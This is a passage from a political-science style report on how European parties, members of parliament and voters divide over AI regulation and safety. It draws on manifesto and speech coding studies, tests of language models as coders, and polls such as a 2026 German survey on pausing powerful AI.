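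This is the clearest evidence here that technology policy can divide parties ideologically, but it has limited relevance to AI safety. The scheme measures how critical a party is of platform capitalism, so a conservative party that wanted compulsory tests for frontier models could still count as a defender of the status quo. The divide may also be less clear outside the four countries studied. Parties' economic and cultural positions were more closely correlated in those countries (0.77) than across the 15 older EU members (0.62). Guglielmo notes that Danish and Swedish social democrats, for example, combine left-wing economics with fairly traditional cultural views.

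Guglielmo has since built a larger database, DigAIpo+, with 38,356 quasi-sentences on digitalisation and AI from manifestos in the Manifesto Project's collection. According to *Common Good or Good for Commodities?*, people and machine-learning models coded each statement on eight variables, including its topic and how central the issue is. Another variable separates positions from valence statements, which express goals that nobody opposes, such as trustworthy AI. The distance test requires this distinction. The analysis is still under way, and Guglielmo expects most parties to treat digitalisation mainly as a way to make the economy more competitive and administration more efficient. Güttel is hand-coding a smaller set of manifestos from Germany, France and the UK to see whether statements on digitalisation and AI follow the left–right divide.

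### Frontier models, loss of control and a pause

The British manifestos of 2024 come closest to addressing AI safety. Of the eight parties Tucker covers, Reform UK and Plaid Cymru made no pledges on AI. The Liberal Democrats and Greens wanted the UK to regulate AI within EU and international frameworks, the SNP wanted its use in the public sector to be open and ethical, and the DUP wanted stronger rules against deepfakes and other threats to democracy.

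Labour promised to impose robust regulation on companies with the most powerful models. The Conservatives favoured freer innovation and said it went together with British leadership in global AI safety. By Tucker's account, one party in eight had a pledge on frontier models, and none had one on loss of control or a pause. Labour and the Conservatives differed on binding rules, but neither campaigned against AI safety, and Labour's pledge was a small part of a manifesto of more than 100 pages.

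Analyses of the manifestos for Germany's February 2025 election looked at other aspects of AI. *Übersicht der Wahlprogramme zur Bundestagswahl 2025* (2024), a collection of the programmes by the digital industry association Bitkom, quotes the Christian Democrats describing sovereign AI and cloud applications as the decisive condition for re-industrialising the country. This position concerns industry and leaves open whether frontier models need tests. In *AI analysis of the German federal elections*, Küsters used a language model to score how much each paragraph of the manifestos was about the future. The SPD, Greens and Liberals scored slightly higher than the Christian Democrats, while the AfD, the Left and the BSW, a party that split from the Left, scored lower. The scores separate established parties from their challengers more than left from right. Küsters also found that the parties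 offered few concrete proposals, which makes the distance between them hard to measure.

Manifestos also lag behind events. Dutch parties wrote theirs for an October 2025 election and Swedish parties for a September 2026 election, before the European Parliament debated AI in October and OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits in December. The next European election is in 2029, so a party family could change its position on AI and change it back without either change appearing in a European manifesto.

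### What expert surveys add

The main expert survey in Europe, the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, asks political scientists to place parties on numerical scales. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 609 specialists placed 279 parties in 31 countries. The new questions in that round were about limits on executive power and the independence of judges. Güttel's complaint about the main datasets applies here too, and no comparable expert survey places parties on AI.

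The survey still helps predict what positions parties might take on AI. By 2024, parties' positions on the economy were effectively uncorrelated with their positions on European integration, while the correlation between their positions on European integration and immigration had risen to 0.53. The AI Act is both a burden on business and an EU law, so parties would line up quite differently if they judged it as economic regulation than if they judged it as a transfer of power to the EU.

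The radical right is the hardest party family to predict. Rovny and colleagues place France's National Rally vaguely on the economic centre-left, but Spain's Vox and Germany's AfD on the economic right. A nationalist party on the economic centre-left has more reason to want strict rules for American technology companies than one on the right. Radical right parties are therefore less likely to unite on binding safety rules, unless hostility to the Commission outweighs their economic differences.

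### Language models as coders

Researchers could use language models to code every European manifesto within days of publication. In the largest recent test, Li and Fang gave eight models up to 150,000 manifesto statements that people had already coded, from 48 countries and in 32 languages. Four cheap models chose the correct category for 21 to 34 per cent of the statements. Stronger models did so for 31 to 48 per cent of a smaller sample, and the best of them chose the correct domain for 65 per cent. ManifestoBERTa, which the Manifesto Project trained on its own coded texts, chose the correct category for 52 per cent of another subset.

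These scores are better than they sound, because choosing among 56 categories is hard for people too. In an older test that Li and Fang recalculated, human coders agreed with the official answer on average 47 per cent of the time for a British text and 60 per cent for one from New Zealand. The models were also at a disadvantage because they saw each statement without its context and mostly ran with little or no reasoning. A researcher studying AI would ask easier questions, such as whether a sentence is about AI and whether it supports stricter rules.

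For AI safety, the kinds of errors matter more than the overall score. All eight models most often mistook statements against economic growth for statements on environmental protection, a broader and more familiar subject. They could just as easily classify a sentence about catastrophic misuse as one about AI regulation in general, which would lower the count for the attention test. Changing the setting that controls randomness barely affected accuracy, but it changed 24 to 36 per cent of individual answers. Such errors may largely cancel out across hundreds of statements, but they can decide the result when there are only six statements on loss of control.

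*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj, 2026) tested a different method on 41 manifestos from the 2024 European election. Three models scored every sentence on environmental protection and climate change, and the researchers averaged the results. The models ranked 25 parties in much the same order as the Chapel Hill experts, with correlations of 0.82 for environmental protection and 0.86 for climate change. But they rated parties about three-quarters of a point greener than the experts did on a five-point scale. Corti and Siraj attribute this mainly to the gap between what parties promise and what they do. Promises on AI could easily produce a similar gap.

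The results on attention are a bigger problem. GPT-4o judged only 4 per cent of the sentences to be on topic, compared with 23 per cent for Claude and 25 per cent for Gemini. A sixfold difference between models could put the same manifesto well below or well above a 1 per cent threshold. The models and the experts agreed moderately on how much parties emphasised environmental protection (0.45), but hardly at all on how much they emphasised climate change (0.04).

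The models were far less reliable without the manifestos. When Attia and Chudziak had seven models answer questions about eight Japanese and South Korean parties from memory, the models correctly named the party that emphasised an issue most in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for the best fixed guess. But they correctly rated a single party's emphasis on an issue, on a four-level scale, only 22 per cent of the time, while giving the same answer every time would have been right 38 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose to 96 per cent when the prompt included the coded levels. Asking a chatbot how much a party cares about AI safety is therefore a poor substitute for reading its manifesto.

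Few sentences in a manifesto deal with AI risk, so a person can check every one that a model flags. Finding out how many the model missed is harder and requires hand-coding a sample of the sentences it did not flag.

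## What members of parliament say about AI

Members of parliament speak in every sitting week, so debate records can show changes that manifestos miss. The largest study of what members say about AI is *Meeting the Coming Wave*, by Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg. It covers AI and work, so it is evidence on AI safety only by analogy. But it shows in detail how party families divide when their members have to talk about AI, and researchers could use the same methods to study safety.

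### From 1.5 million speeches to 5,317

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from the official records of 33 national parliaments, from January 2023 to April 2026. They left out procedural remarks and anything the chair said. Where a parliament has two houses, they used full sittings of the lower one. Twenty of the 33 parliaments are European, including those of Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and the United Kingdom. The other 13 include those of the United States, Kenya and Singapore. They included countries whose records they could recover speech by speech, so the sample is not random. Hungary, Romania and the European Parliament are missing.

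Because AI is a rare subject in parliament, Chueri and Törnberg searched for speeches in two stages. They first looked for words for AI, automation and related technologies in each language. They kept the word lists broad because the second stage could remove irrelevant speeches but not recover missed ones. This produced 19,411 speeches, about one in 78 of all speeches. They then used a language model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify the speeches that connected AI to work. This left 5,317, or about one in 285 of all speeches. Of these, 3,076 dealt with work directly, for example with jobs, wages or employers' control over staff. The rest made a looser connection, such as through productivity.

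### How the model coded the speeches

The model also recorded how each speaker described AI's effect on work and what they wanted done about it. The description, or diagnosis, could be a threat, an opportunity or both. There were four possible responses:

- regulation and restriction, which runs from workers' rights over automated decisions to bans
- enablement and investment, such as money for infrastructure or help for firms that adopt AI
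- training
- compensation, such as unemployment insurance, shorter working hours or a basic income

A speech could have up to two diagnoses and two responses. The model received each speech in its original language, without the name of the speaker's party, although the text often reveals the party.

To check the model, a person coded 538 speeches. The person and the model agreed on whether a speech was about AI and work in 97.8 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.947. By the person's judgement, 96.9 per cent of the speeches the model selected were relevant, and the model found 95.7 per cent of all the relevant speeches. The F1 score, which combines these two kinds of measure and also has a maximum of 1, was 0.893 for diagnoses and 0.878 for responses. A second person then coded 190 deliberately difficult speeches. Agreement on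 relevance fell to 85.8 per cent and kappa to 0.679, but the F1 scores fell only to 0.891 and 0.828.

These figures are much better than those for models that sort manifesto statements into 56 categories. The task was easier because there were only a few categories and human coders had already refined the instructions for difficult cases. High agreement means that the model applies the categories as a person would, but the categories may not fit every question, including questions about AI safety.

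Raw percentages by party family would mislead. Speakers in some countries are gloomier about AI whatever their party, and some parties made only a handful of relevant speeches. Chueri and Törnberg therefore used a multilevel model, which has this form:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = overall level + year + party family + country + party

Here *p* is the expected share of a party's speeches in a given year that contain, for example, a threat diagnosis. The logarithm converts this share, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number without limits, so that the effects on the right can be added together. The model also estimates how much countries and parties usually vary, and it pulls estimates based on few speeches towards the average. If a party gave only three relevant speeches, all of them about threats, the model would estimate its share at below 100 per cent. The party-family term measures how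 greens, for instance, tend to differ from conservatives after accounting for country and year.

### Enabling AI or regulating it

Enablement and investment made up 55.2 per cent of all the responses to AI in speeches by members of parliament, regulation and restriction 21.8 per cent, and training 20.6 per cent. Compensation made up only 2.3 per cent, although earlier research on automation had led political scientists to expect parties to disagree over how much to help workers replaced by machines. Parties of every family mentioned training at similar rates, but they divided over whether governments should speed up the adoption of AI or set conditions on it. Chueri and Törnberg call this division the enablement–regulation axis.

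For each party family, the table shows percentages of the speeches that contain a clear diagnosis. These can add up to more than 100 because a speech may mention both a threat and an opportunity.

| Party family | Diagnosis | Leading response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90%, opportunity in under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | Leans towards threat, less strongly | Regulation and enablement about equal |
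| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equal | Enablement and investment |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Enablement and investment |
| Radical right | Much the same, with threat slightly more common | Enablement and investment |

Radical-right members talked about AI much as conservatives did, emphasizing competitiveness and national strength. This is surprising because several studies have found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties, which gives these parties an obvious reason to attack AI. Social democrats look moderate on average because they are split between members who described AI as a threat and usually wanted regulation, and members who described it as an opportunity and overwhelmingly wanted investment.

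*Political Ideology, Artificial Intelligence (AI), and Labor Markets* (Hunter, 2026) also found that ideology significantly affected how worried party members were about job losses from AI and whether they wanted rules to protect workers. The study analysed party members' interviews, speeches and debates from 2016 to 2025 in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies.

No party family clearly spoke about AI and work more than the others. Liberals spoke about it slightly more, and greens and the radical left slightly less, but the margins of error overlap heavily. The parties most in favour of restricting AI are therefore not campaigning on it more than the rest, at least in parliament.

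In these results, "regulation" includes several different aims. Chueri and Törnberg grouped short summaries of the speeches by topic in an exploratory analysis. The largest topic under regulation, with 36.1 per cent, was protection for copyright, the creative industries and the media. Safeguards against job losses made up 27.2 per cent, and human oversight and limits on management by algorithm made up 13.0 per cent. The remaining 23.7 per cent was regulation compatible with innovation, which a business-friendly liberal could support. Similarly, 14.8 per cent of the threat topics concerned falling behind in the AI economy, and a speaker with that worry probably wants more AI.

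### Government and opposition

A separate comparison that allowed for party family, country and year found that governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to talk about AI and work, to call AI an opportunity and to favour enablement. Opposition parties leaned towards calling AI a threat and favouring regulation. The two groups hardly differed on training. These differences were secondary to ideological ones, and the comparison cannot show that taking office changes a party's position, because parties that win office may differ from other parties in other ways.

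Office could plausibly have this effect, though, because ministers answer for economic growth and understaffed public services, and they usually have a national AI strategy to defend. Five Star went through something similar on vaccines when it took over the Italian health ministry.

Governing parties will not always want fewer restrictions than the opposition. Early in the Covid pandemic they wanted more, presumably because ministers would be blamed for deaths. On frontier models, a minister might fear failing to prevent a disaster or driving the industry abroad. The fear of driving industry abroad has been stronger in debates about work. A serious accident could reverse that within weeks, and governing parties might then want stricter rules than the opposition.

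### How much attention AI gets

Speeches about AI and work rose from 0.19 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 0.57 per cent in the first four months of 2026. The share of speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06 to 1.70 per cent, and the share of those that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent.

| Share of all speeches | 2023 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the search for AI words | 1.06% | 1.70% |
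| Of which about AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| Of which about anything else | 0.87% | 1.13% |

Speeches on AI and work tripled their share and accounted for three-fifths of the growth in AI speeches. Other AI speeches grew by about 30 per cent. The total rose by just under 20 per cent a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) found a roughly similar increase of 21.3 per cent in 2024 in mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries.

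AI risk would have had to be the subject of 59 per cent of the speeches the search found to reach the attention test's 1 per cent threshold in early 2026. If speeches on work and speeches on severe harm did not overlap, AI risk would have needed 89 per cent of the remainder, leaving almost none for data centres, deepfakes, schools or hospitals. The true share is lower still, because a speech counts in full even if the speaker mentions AI only once in ten minutes. AI risk almost certainly failed the test by a wide margin across these parliaments up to April 2026.

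Chueri and Törnberg's corpus misses some of the debates where safety came up. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes British parliamentary records, has transcripts of a December 2025 debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and a January 2026 debate in the House of Lords on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The corpus excludes the Lords because it is an upper house, and it probably excludes Westminster Hall too. Members can raise unusual subjects in such places because no vote follows. But a few more hours of debate would not bring the share anywhere near 1 per cent.

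### The European results and the European Parliament

Among the European countries in the study, members of parliament in Spain, Belgium and Italy were more likely than most to describe AI as a threat to work, while those in Germany strongly tended to describe it as an opportunity. These country figures are rough because a parliament needed only 25 speeches with a clear main diagnosis and 20 with a clear main response to be included. In the study's two European example speeches, a member of Germany's Left Party called for public rules because AI put workers at risk, and a British Labour member acknowledged that AI would displace workers but emphasised free training.

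The estimates by party family pool all 33 parliaments. Leaving out Singapore and Taiwan, where members talked most about AI and work, did not change the pattern. But the statistical model has only one term for each family, so it assumes that the typical gap between greens and conservatives is the same in Canada as in Denmark. If the gap were wider in Europe, the estimates would mostly not show it. Green parties outside Europe sit mainly in countries such as Australia and New Zealand, so the green results probably reflect Europe better than the conservative results do.

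Studies of the European Parliament's records look at AI more generally. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares debates from 2014 to 2024 in the European Parliament, the US Congress, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release in 2022, mainly because members were concerned about ethics and regulation. Members of the European Parliament emphasised ethical governance, while members of Congress emphasised defence and Singapore's members linked AI to innovation and the workforce.

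CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, which found that the Parliament's documents kept to much the same narrative from 2020 to 2024, in which AI has great potential and coordinated rules can govern it effectively. ChatGPT hardly changed this narrative. Members could still have talked about AI far more often while continuing to describe it in the same way.

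Goldmann's *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments* compares 18 documents from the European Parliament with 25 from the Bundestag, with about 1,400 narratives coded by hand. Preliminary findings suggest that both parliaments mostly tell "stories of control", a term from research on policy narratives for accounts in which a problem is real but policy can manage it. This is close to the opposite of the fear in AI safety that a system could escape human control. The second most common type was stories of things getting better in the European Parliament and stories of decline in the Bundestag. German members' optimism about AI and work may therefore not extend to AI in general, though the two studies cover different documents and periods.

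Before the AI Act, members of the European Parliament who discussed AI's risks often meant unfair treatment. In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) used hearings of the Parliament's special committee on AI to study members' views on bias and discrimination. In research on these debates, a category called "AI risk" could therefore consist largely of speeches about biased software.

To test a coding method in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, Kubli (2025) collected 133 European Parliament debates from 2000 to 2023 that mentioned AI, with 5,019 speeches and 19,538 sentences. A language model suggested 83 possible frames, meaning ways of presenting AI, and Kubli reduced them to 11. These include "AI Risks" and "AI Concerns", but neither separates severe harm from everyday harm.

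Coding was hard even with so short a list. Two trained assistants agreed on the frame of a sentence 83 per cent of the time, for a chance-corrected score (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.60. Kubli then tested the model only on sentences where the assistants had agreed, which left out the hardest ones. It got 79 per cent of the specific frames right, but its precision, the share of its labels that were correct, was only 0.40. The low precision probably comes from rare frames, where a few wrong labels can outnumber the right ones, and loss of control would be a very rare frame.

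### Would parties divide the same way over AI safety?

On AI and work, the party families clearly disagree about whether AI is mainly a threat or an opportunity, and they are further apart than in their manifestos. But the distance test concerns binding safety rules, and the enablement–regulation axis can't show where parties stand on those. A party that wants both public data centres and compulsory tests for frontier models would count on both sides. The coding scheme also has no category for opposing rules, so a conservative who praises investment and never mentions regulation is coded much like one who wants to repeal it.

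Some of the arguments about work would also apply to safety. The mainstream right and radical right both argue that Europe is falling behind in the AI economy, which is a reason to oppose slowing down frontier models as well as limiting adoption. If parties divided over safety as they have over work, supporters of strict rules would be well short of a majority in the European Parliament. Even if every Socialist joined the Left and Greens, they would have only 233 seats.

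Other arguments would not carry over to AI safety. Organised groups such as unions and writers' associations support copyright and job protection, and the radical left has long spoken for workers against employers. Nobody's job depends directly on whether a regulator tests if a model can help make a biological weapon. Conservatives who want a strong state in matters of security could support mandatory testing, as Axel Voss does, without changing their views on employment law. I expect the party families to line up on safety in a similar order to the one on work, but with the mainstream right much less united.

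That is a guess, but researchers could check it fairly easily. The search for AI words found 14,094 speeches that the model then excluded because they had too little to do with work. Most speeches on severe harm from AI are probably among them, and Chueri and Törnberg plan to publish their data and code. Researchers would need to determine whether each speech concerns severe harm and whether the speaker supports or opposes a binding rule.

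The main difficulty is that speeches about severe harm are so rare. Suppose that they make up 2 per cent of those speeches, or about 280. A model that found 95 per cent of them but also wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest would return about 268 correct speeches and 276 wrong ones. It would classify about 98 per cent of all the speeches correctly, but more than half of its list would be mistakes. A person would have to read all 544, which would take a few weeks. With so few speeches divided among 33 countries and seven party families, many parties would have one or none, and the multilevel model would rely mostly on averages.

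The same researchers would need newer records to cover the autumn of 2026, because the existing collections are large but mostly too old. *Llama meets EU* (2024) introduced a corpus of about 87,000 European Parliament speeches, labelled by party group and ending in 2023. According to *Affective Polarization across European Parliaments* (2025), version 4.0 of ParlaMint, a widely used collection of national debates, mostly covers 2015 to mid-2022, so for most countries it ends before ChatGPT's release. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) adds topic labels to version 5.0, which has 8 million speeches from 28 national and regional parliaments. These include Hungary's, which Chueri and Törnberg's corpus lacks, but not Germany's. Neither corpus includes Romania's.

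An investigation using the detection tool Pangram found that 68 of the 150 members of the Dutch lower house had used AI at least once to help write a speech or statement (Darroch, 2026, *Nearly half of Dutch MPs use AI to write speeches in parliament*). Most of them admitted it when journalists asked. If members of rival parties use the same few chatbots to write speeches about AI, the speeches may be similar, which would make the parties look closer on AI in the parliamentary record than they are.

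## What voters think about AI rules, and how far party explains it

Members of parliament divide largely by party family over AI and work, but their voters divide much less, at least over whether AI needs rules. In the autumn of 2025 the pollster YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain whether they would prioritise effective government regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or free development, even if that left the industry less regulated. In each country, between 55 and 73 per cent chose regulation and between 11 and 20 per cent chose free development.

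That question is about AI regulation in general, and people are likely to favour regulation described as "effective". IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025) offered 3,010 adults in ten European countries a broader choice of technological goals for Europe. Safety and resilience came first for 42 per cent, inclusion for 36 per cent and competitiveness for only 22 per cent, although most members of parliament talk about competitiveness.

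### Jobs, profits and ideology

The largest recent European survey on AI rules is mostly about jobs. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Britain, South Korea and the United States. The article dates the interviews to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–25 in another, both long before the debate on frontier AI in September 2026.

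A majority of respondents in every country surveyed supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Support ranged from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in Britain. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest in scenarios where AI destroyed jobs without bringing firms extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

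People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario affected views more than ideology did. Radical-right voters responded to the scenario as much as anyone, so they might be receptive if a radical-right party promised to protect workers from AI. Radical-right members of parliament, however, mostly talk about AI as conservatives do.

Party matters more when the proposed rule is a familiar kind of economic policy. In May 2026 YouGov found that 47 per cent of Britons supported a tax on work done by AI instead of people, and 20 per cent opposed it. Support was 55 to 58 per cent among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green, but 38 per cent among Conservative voters and 34 per cent among Reform UK voters. The word "tax" probably explains much of this gap of about 20 points.

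### A German poll on pausing AI

A German poll is the closest thing to a direct test of whether voters divide by party on AI safety. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI systems could escape human control. Between 11 and 14 September, YouGov interviewed 2,161 eligible German voters for a policy briefing published by the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. It asked whether they would support a temporary halt to developing especially powerful AI if experts seriously doubted that the risks could be controlled. According to *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026) ("large majority for a pause in AI development"), a report by the news agency epd, 64 per cent said yes, 20 per cent said no and 17 per cent didn't know.

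Most voters of every party supported the pause, from 72 per cent of Green voters to 61 per cent of AfD voters. If the sample matched the 2025 election result, it included about 200 Green voters and 370 AfD voters, and the margin of error on the 11-point gap would be about eight points. The gap is therefore probably real but small, so on this evidence AI safety fails the sorting test in Germany.

The wording made it easy to say yes, since it presented experts' serious doubts as a given and mentioned no downside, such as letting China get ahead. The interviews also took place within days of Coxon's warning. Support would probably be lower, and the gap between parties perhaps wider, if people were asked to weigh the pause against jobs or national security.

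The 2025 question about regulation did mention a cost. Among the 1,001 German adults in YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025), the gap between the Greens and the AfD was 24 points. The table compares the two polls and adds a 2025 question on whether EU rules for social media companies are too relaxed.

| Voters of | Support a pause (2026) | Put AI regulation first (2025) | Don't know (2025) | Regulation first, among those who chose a side | Social media rules too relaxed (2025) |
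|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 72% | 76% | 10% | 84% | 60% |
| SPD | 70% | 63% | 21% | 80% | 49% |
| Left | 67% | not shown | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| CDU/CSU | 63% | 60% | 16% | 71% | 49% |
| AfD | 61% | 52% | 30% | 74% | 29% |

More than half of the gap between Greens and the AfD on AI regulation comes from AfD voters who said they didn't know. Among people with an opinion, the gap shrinks to ten points, which is within the margin of error for groups of this size, and AfD voters supported regulation about as much as Christian Democrats did. AfD voters were also the most likely of the four groups to say AI had a negative effect on society, at 49 per cent, compared with 43 per cent of Greens. They may distrust the governments that would write the rules as much as they distrust the technology.

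Social media regulation is a more partisan issue than AI regulation. Only 29 per cent of AfD voters thought the EU's social media rules were too relaxed, and the gap between them and Green voters is still about 30 points when those who didn't know are excluded. YouGov (2025) suggests that partisanship explains far-right voters' attitudes to these rules better than ideology, because they may expect stricter rules to be used against their own parties. In Italy, where the radical right governs, Brothers of Italy voters were the most likely to call the rules too relaxed. If safety rules for AI models came to look like rules about what chatbots may say, radical-right voters whose parties are in opposition might turn against them for the same reason.

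Voters may also care who regulates AI. In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to do so (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). The National (2025) reported that trust in the United States was highest among people on the right. A rule with broad support as a national measure could therefore divide supporters of European integration from supporters of national sovereignty if the EU enforced it.

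### Continental Europe, Britain and the United States

*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a poll about AI by the firm Mandate, covering nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Fifty per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35 per cent of people in the seven continental European countries. As many as 57 per cent of progressive voters in Britain and the United States saw AI as harmful, while similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers. Hostility to AI on the left is therefore, for now, more common in Britain and the United States than in continental Europe.

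Dessewffy attributes the difference partly to Europe's distance from the frontier AI race and partly to the fact that it has not yet had a wave of job losses. Data centres also bother Europeans less. About 63 per cent of Americans said having one next door would be bad news, while the share in European countries was a third to a half of that. Familiarity may play a part, since 65 per cent of Spaniards used a chatbot every week but only 37 per cent of Britons did. But people who dislike AI also avoid it, so attitudes could explain the usage figures.

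Opinion varies more within Europe than this comparison suggests. In the Pew survey, concern about AI was highest in the United States, followed by Italy, and Greece was also near the top. Opinions on whether AI could destroy humanity follow a different pattern. The research firm Public First polled six Western countries for Politico in September 2026. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that 62.3 per cent of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to think so. In the United States the share was about two-thirds, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

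Even so, almost two-thirds of Germans supported a pause, so people can want limits on AI without expecting it to cause extinction. The French figure also includes everyone who called the risk moderate, which is an easy answer for someone without a firm view. Because it is a national total, it doesn't show whether French voters' fears differ by party.

Men are more positive about AI than women in every country that Mandate surveyed. Dessewffy suggests that deepfakes and harassment, which mostly target women, may explain part of this. Men also use AI more. In France 32 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women use it at least weekly in their personal lives, and YouGov found similar gaps in Spain and Poland.

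In the 2025 German data, 56 per cent of women put regulation first, compared with 62 per cent of men, because more women didn't know (30 per cent, against 14 per cent of men). Among those who chose a side, 81 per cent of women and 72 per cent of men put regulation first. Twenty-four per cent of men and 16 per cent of women opposed the pause. AfD voters are disproportionately men, so some of the small party gap on the pause may be a gender gap. The sorting test requires separating the two, but the published figures don't.

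American opinion shows how quickly a political divide over AI can open. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide by party, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling the risks very serious.

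Americans agree more on what the government should do. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which leaves little room for a party divide. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view and that the concern crossed party lines. Republican and Democratic leaders have begun to fight over AI, but the same article reports that few people thought either party was better at handling it.

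The two gaps aren't directly comparable because the American figures measure worry and the German ones measure views on a specific policy. European voters could also come to disagree about how dangerous AI is while still agreeing that an inspector should test it.

### What happens when a politician talks about AI

Polls can't show whether voters would follow their party on AI. The best available experiment tests whether a politician's argument changes people's minds, which is a slightly different question. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in October and early November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician or no statement.

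The optimistic statement promised to promote AI and automation, saying they would raise productivity and create jobs. The pessimistic one promised to protect workers, saying AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. The balanced one combined both. Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three online petitions that matched the statements.

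Among respondents given no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed these shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
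| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

These effects were modest, and the groups no longer differed when the researchers interviewed 2,991 of the same people again a couple of months later. The effects were similar for people on the left and right. The statements mostly weakened existing views. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI, while the other two made optimists more worried about jobs. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI moves people towards the middle and makes them less likely to act, which would explain why parties avoid it.

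The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. The politician had no party, so respondents had no party cue to follow or reject, and they didn't read two rivals attacking each other. An AfD voter might react differently to the same warning from a Green minister and from the AfD's own leader. The experiment was also about jobs, not catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The pessimistic statement, the closest of the three to a safety warning, raised demand for intervention without making people less willing to sign.

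The closest European evidence on how voters respond to a real cue from their own party is still the Austrian Freedom Party's reversal on Covid. Its voters came to see the virus as less dangerous after hearing the party's new message repeatedly for months.

### The undecided

Dessewffy counts 41 to 45 per cent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary as neutral or undecided about AI's merits. In a King's College London survey of 2,000 people in Britain in April 2026, 26 to 34 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed with each of six statements about AI (Simperl, 2026). The British public was still more negative than positive overall (King's College London, 2026). Such a large neutral or undecided group could be open to cues from parties.

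But people who are neutral about AI can still have a view on regulating it. In the German poll of 2025, 38 per cent felt neither positive nor negative about AI and 3 per cent didn't know, which together match Dessewffy's German figure of 41 per cent. Only 22 per cent of the same sample had no view on regulation, so at least 19 per cent had no leaning for or against AI but had taken a side on regulation. Most people who took a side wanted regulation.

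This limits what parties could achieve by winning over the undecided. Suppose that AfD leaders campaigned against AI regulation and every undecided AfD voter in that poll followed them. The party's voters would still favour regulation by 52 per cent to 48. If every undecided Green voter came to support it, 86 per cent of Green voters would favour it. The gap would be 34 points, but most voters in both parties would still favour regulation. To create a clear majority against regulation among AfD voters, the party's leaders would have to change the minds of people who had already chosen it.

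Undecided voters might also ignore the parties. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, people without clear prior beliefs accounted for the fall in willingness to sign a petition. Hearing a politician talk about AI seems to have put some of them off acting. A party that wanted to turn them for or against safety rules would probably need to repeat its message for much longer than one survey, and few European parties have said enough about AI risk to start persuading them.

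## The European Parliament from the AI Act to the debate on slowing frontier AI

Voters of different parties mostly agree that AI needs rules. Since 2023, members of the European Parliament, who write many of those rules, have passed the AI Act, loosened it, approved an international treaty on AI and called for another modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Parliament publishes how each member voted. Most Greens, Socialists, liberals and members of the European People's Party (EPP) supported the first three measures, and probably the fourth. Most members to the right of the EPP voted for the AI Act in 2024, but in 2026 most of them supported neither the changes to it nor the approved treaty. None of these votes was about frontier models alone, so they are better evidence on AI regulation in general than on AI safety.

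### The AI Act

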